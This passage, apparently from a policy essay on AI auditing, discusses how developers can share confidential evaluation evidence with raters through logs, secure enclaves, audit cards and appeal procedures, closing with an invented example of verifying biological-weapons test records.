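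The developer could instead log only the number, length and timing of queries. That might reveal an attempt to copy the model through mass querying, but would not reveal an evaluator's request for a single dangerous recipe. A neutral intermediary could keep the full logs and open them only if the developer had specific grounds for suspicion. The paper also proposes an intermediary but says developers are likely to resist giving up control.

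Less secrecy could make audits more effective. After an early audit by METR, then called ARC, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their methods. The paper replies that a developer can provide most of this help by sharing more information about the model. The evaluators might waste some time rediscovering what the developer already knows, but their work would be more independent.

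A rater who only reads documents has fewer secrets, such as draft grades for other companies. The form should not require her to disclose them, because the developer does not need them to process her request.

### Secure enclaves and their limits

Engineers have tried to reduce the need for trust with secure enclaves (also called trusted execution environments), areas of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. In a typical design, the developer loads an encrypted model and the evaluator loads encrypted questions. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases only the results both sides agreed to share, so the developer doesn't see the questions and the evaluator doesn't see the weights.

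The pilot by Trask and his co-authors showed that this could work on a small scale, but it handled only benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. An evaluator who wants to adapt her questions to the model's replies, or examine its internal activity, needs a more flexible system.

In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising way to keep a test's inputs private, but did not know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. They also warned of side-channel attacks, in which a skilled intruder infers secrets from a computer's power use or response time. Homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to work on data without decrypting it, was far from ready for modern language models.

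Other tools address narrower problems. A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and even a small change to the file changes the code. If a developer gives an evaluator the hash of the model she tested, she can later check whether another file is the same model. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle let a developer show that a model had passed a test without revealing the model, though Tlaie and Farrell were unsure whether the method would work for the largest models.

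Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI system summarise records that are too sensitive to share directly. This would protect the records, but an assessor would struggle to detect errors in the summary if, unlike the investigators at OpenAI, they could not read the originals.

None of these tools can establish everything a rater might want to know. An enclave can show how a model performs on a test today, but not which version the developer tested last spring or why a manager ignored the results. For such questions, someone still has to read records or talk to staff. Tlaie and Farrell preferred on-site evaluation for security reasons but thought legal and geopolitical obstacles made it impractical as a general international system. Voluntary visits have since become more common, as METR's work at Anthropic and OpenAI shows.

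### Checking the answer and publishing the result

A developer should list the teams it consulted for each answer, so that the assessor can notice if one is missing. It should also have to correct a mistaken answer promptly and send the correction to everyone who relied on the original. The assessor should choose her own sample of records from a complete list and, where possible, compare it with a second source.

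Correct answers can also go out of date, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions no longer apply. A finding about safeguards might lapse when the developer releases a new version or changes its filters.

Before publication, the developer should have a fixed period, perhaps ten business days, to point out factual errors and confidential details. If it does not reply in that time, the assessor may publish. She decides whether to accept a factual correction, and she can judge proposed cuts by the four tests that METR applied to Anthropic's redactions. Brundage and colleagues would send the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators even when the public receives a shorter version, so directors would see any criticisms that the company had removed from the public version.

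The public should still learn how the assessor reached her conclusion. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard set of facts to publish with every evaluation. Of the 20 reports it examined from 2023 to early 2025, only seven specified the access or resources available to the evaluators. Three covered the selection of evaluators, conflicts of interest or contracts, but they mostly described the people who took the tests for comparison with the model. None stated what would make its findings obsolete. Some later reports, including METR's, disclose much more about the terms of the evaluation.

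The proposed card has six headings, and an assessor can fill in most of it without revealing the evidence.

| Heading | What the public could learn |
|---|---|
| Who | The assessors' relevant expertise and background, in anonymous form if necessary |
| What | The question, the model version, what the assessment left out, and what would make the result obsolete |
| How | The method, the form of disclosure, and how to interpret the result |
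| Access and resources | The type of access, the time and staff available, and anything the developer withheld |
| Integrity | Who chose and paid the assessor, any conflicts of interest, and the limits in the contract |
| Review and communication | Who reviewed the draft, what kinds of material they removed, and where to send corrections |

Staufer and colleagues also want evaluators to explain their choices, assumptions and limitations throughout. They acknowledge that this takes time, which small organisations may not have. But a card for a single question would fit on a page, and the assessor could copy much of it from the request form.

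Readers cannot use the card to check a grade that depends on confidential evidence. A rater could publish two grades, one based only on public evidence and one that also counts the confidential evidence. If a company gets a D on public evidence and a B on all the evidence, readers can see how much of the B they are taking on trust, and those who don't trust the rater can use the D.

### Refusals and appeals

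When a developer refuses a request, it should give the requester a reason from a published list, such as danger to the public, another person's privacy, excessive cost or an unsuitable applicant. It should also offer a less revealing form of disclosure if one would help. Once a year it could publish how many requests it received, granted and refused, with the reasons and how long a decision typically took. The requester should be free to say that she asked and what reason she was given, unless that would reveal something dangerous.

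An appeal could go first to a senior employee who took no part in the decision, and then to a neutral reviewer who is allowed to read the disputed material. The intermediary proposed for handling evaluators' logs could also serve as this reviewer. Without a law, the reviewer could not force disclosure, but could publish an opinion on whether the refusal followed the developer's own rules. The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues describe would not fill this role, because it has power over auditors but not over the companies that refuse them.

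The developer should not be able to choose a new reviewer for each dispute, or pay a reviewer more for siding with it. Several developers could fund a shared panel for a fixed term. Requesters might abuse the system too, so the panel could reject repeated appeals about the same material.

### An illustrative request

The following example is invented, including the companies, the model and the findings. A rater wants to know whether a developer's dangerous-capability tests used a model without safeguards.

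| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Requester and date | A nonprofit that rates AI developers; 1 February 2027 |
| Question | Did every biological-weapons test behind the safety claim for Model M use a version without safeguards? |
| Definition | "Without safeguards" means no training to refuse and no active filters |
| Public claim | Model M gives a novice no serious help with biological weapons (system card) |
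| Model version | Released model, identifier M-0417 |
| Purpose | To confirm the soundness of the developer's own tests |
| Form of disclosure | Signed statement, then supervised reading if the answer would change the grade |
| Conflicts of interest | No payments from the developer; one analyst used to work there and will take no part |
| Confidentiality | Standard terms, signed |
| Publication | 15 April 2027, after ten business days for corrections |
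| Decision | Granted on 22 February 2027 |

The developer's head of testing first signs a statement: "Our biological-weapons tests of Model M used a version without safeguards." The rater notices that the word "every" is missing. Under the terms, she may publish this sentence:

> The developer states that it tested Model M without safeguards, but we have not seen its records and cannot confirm that this applies to every test.

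Because the missing word could change the grade, she asks to read the records. They contain questions about pathogens, so she reads them in a supervised room and may note only the date, type and model version of each test. The folder holds 12 records. To check that none are missing, she compares it with the developer's list of computing jobs, which shows 14 tests. Two of those tests crashed before producing any results.

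Nine of the 12 completed tests used a version of Model M without safeguards. The other three, which measured how well the model could plan a long project, used the ordinary version. Model M may have scored badly on those three because it refused to help, not because it lacked the ability.

The rater drafts a sentence that mentions the planning tests. The developer objects that this would show attackers where its knowledge is weakest. She accepts the concern but insists on disclosing the gap, and publishes this:

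> We read the records of 12 completed biological-weapons tests of Model M. Nine used a version without safeguards, and the other three, which covered one important ability, used a version with safeguards.

Suppose she gives half credit for an unverified statement but, once she has seen the records, gives credit in proportion to the number of suitable tests. The developer's score on this indicator then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, even though the records revealed a flaw that the statement had hidden. The developer can earn the remaining 0.25 by repeating the three tests and letting her read the new results.

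Readers still have to trust that the rater read the records correctly and gave the three planning tests the right weight. But another qualified rater can ask to see the same 12 records on the same terms. If he thinks the planning tests matter more than the other nine, he can publish a lower grade and explain why.
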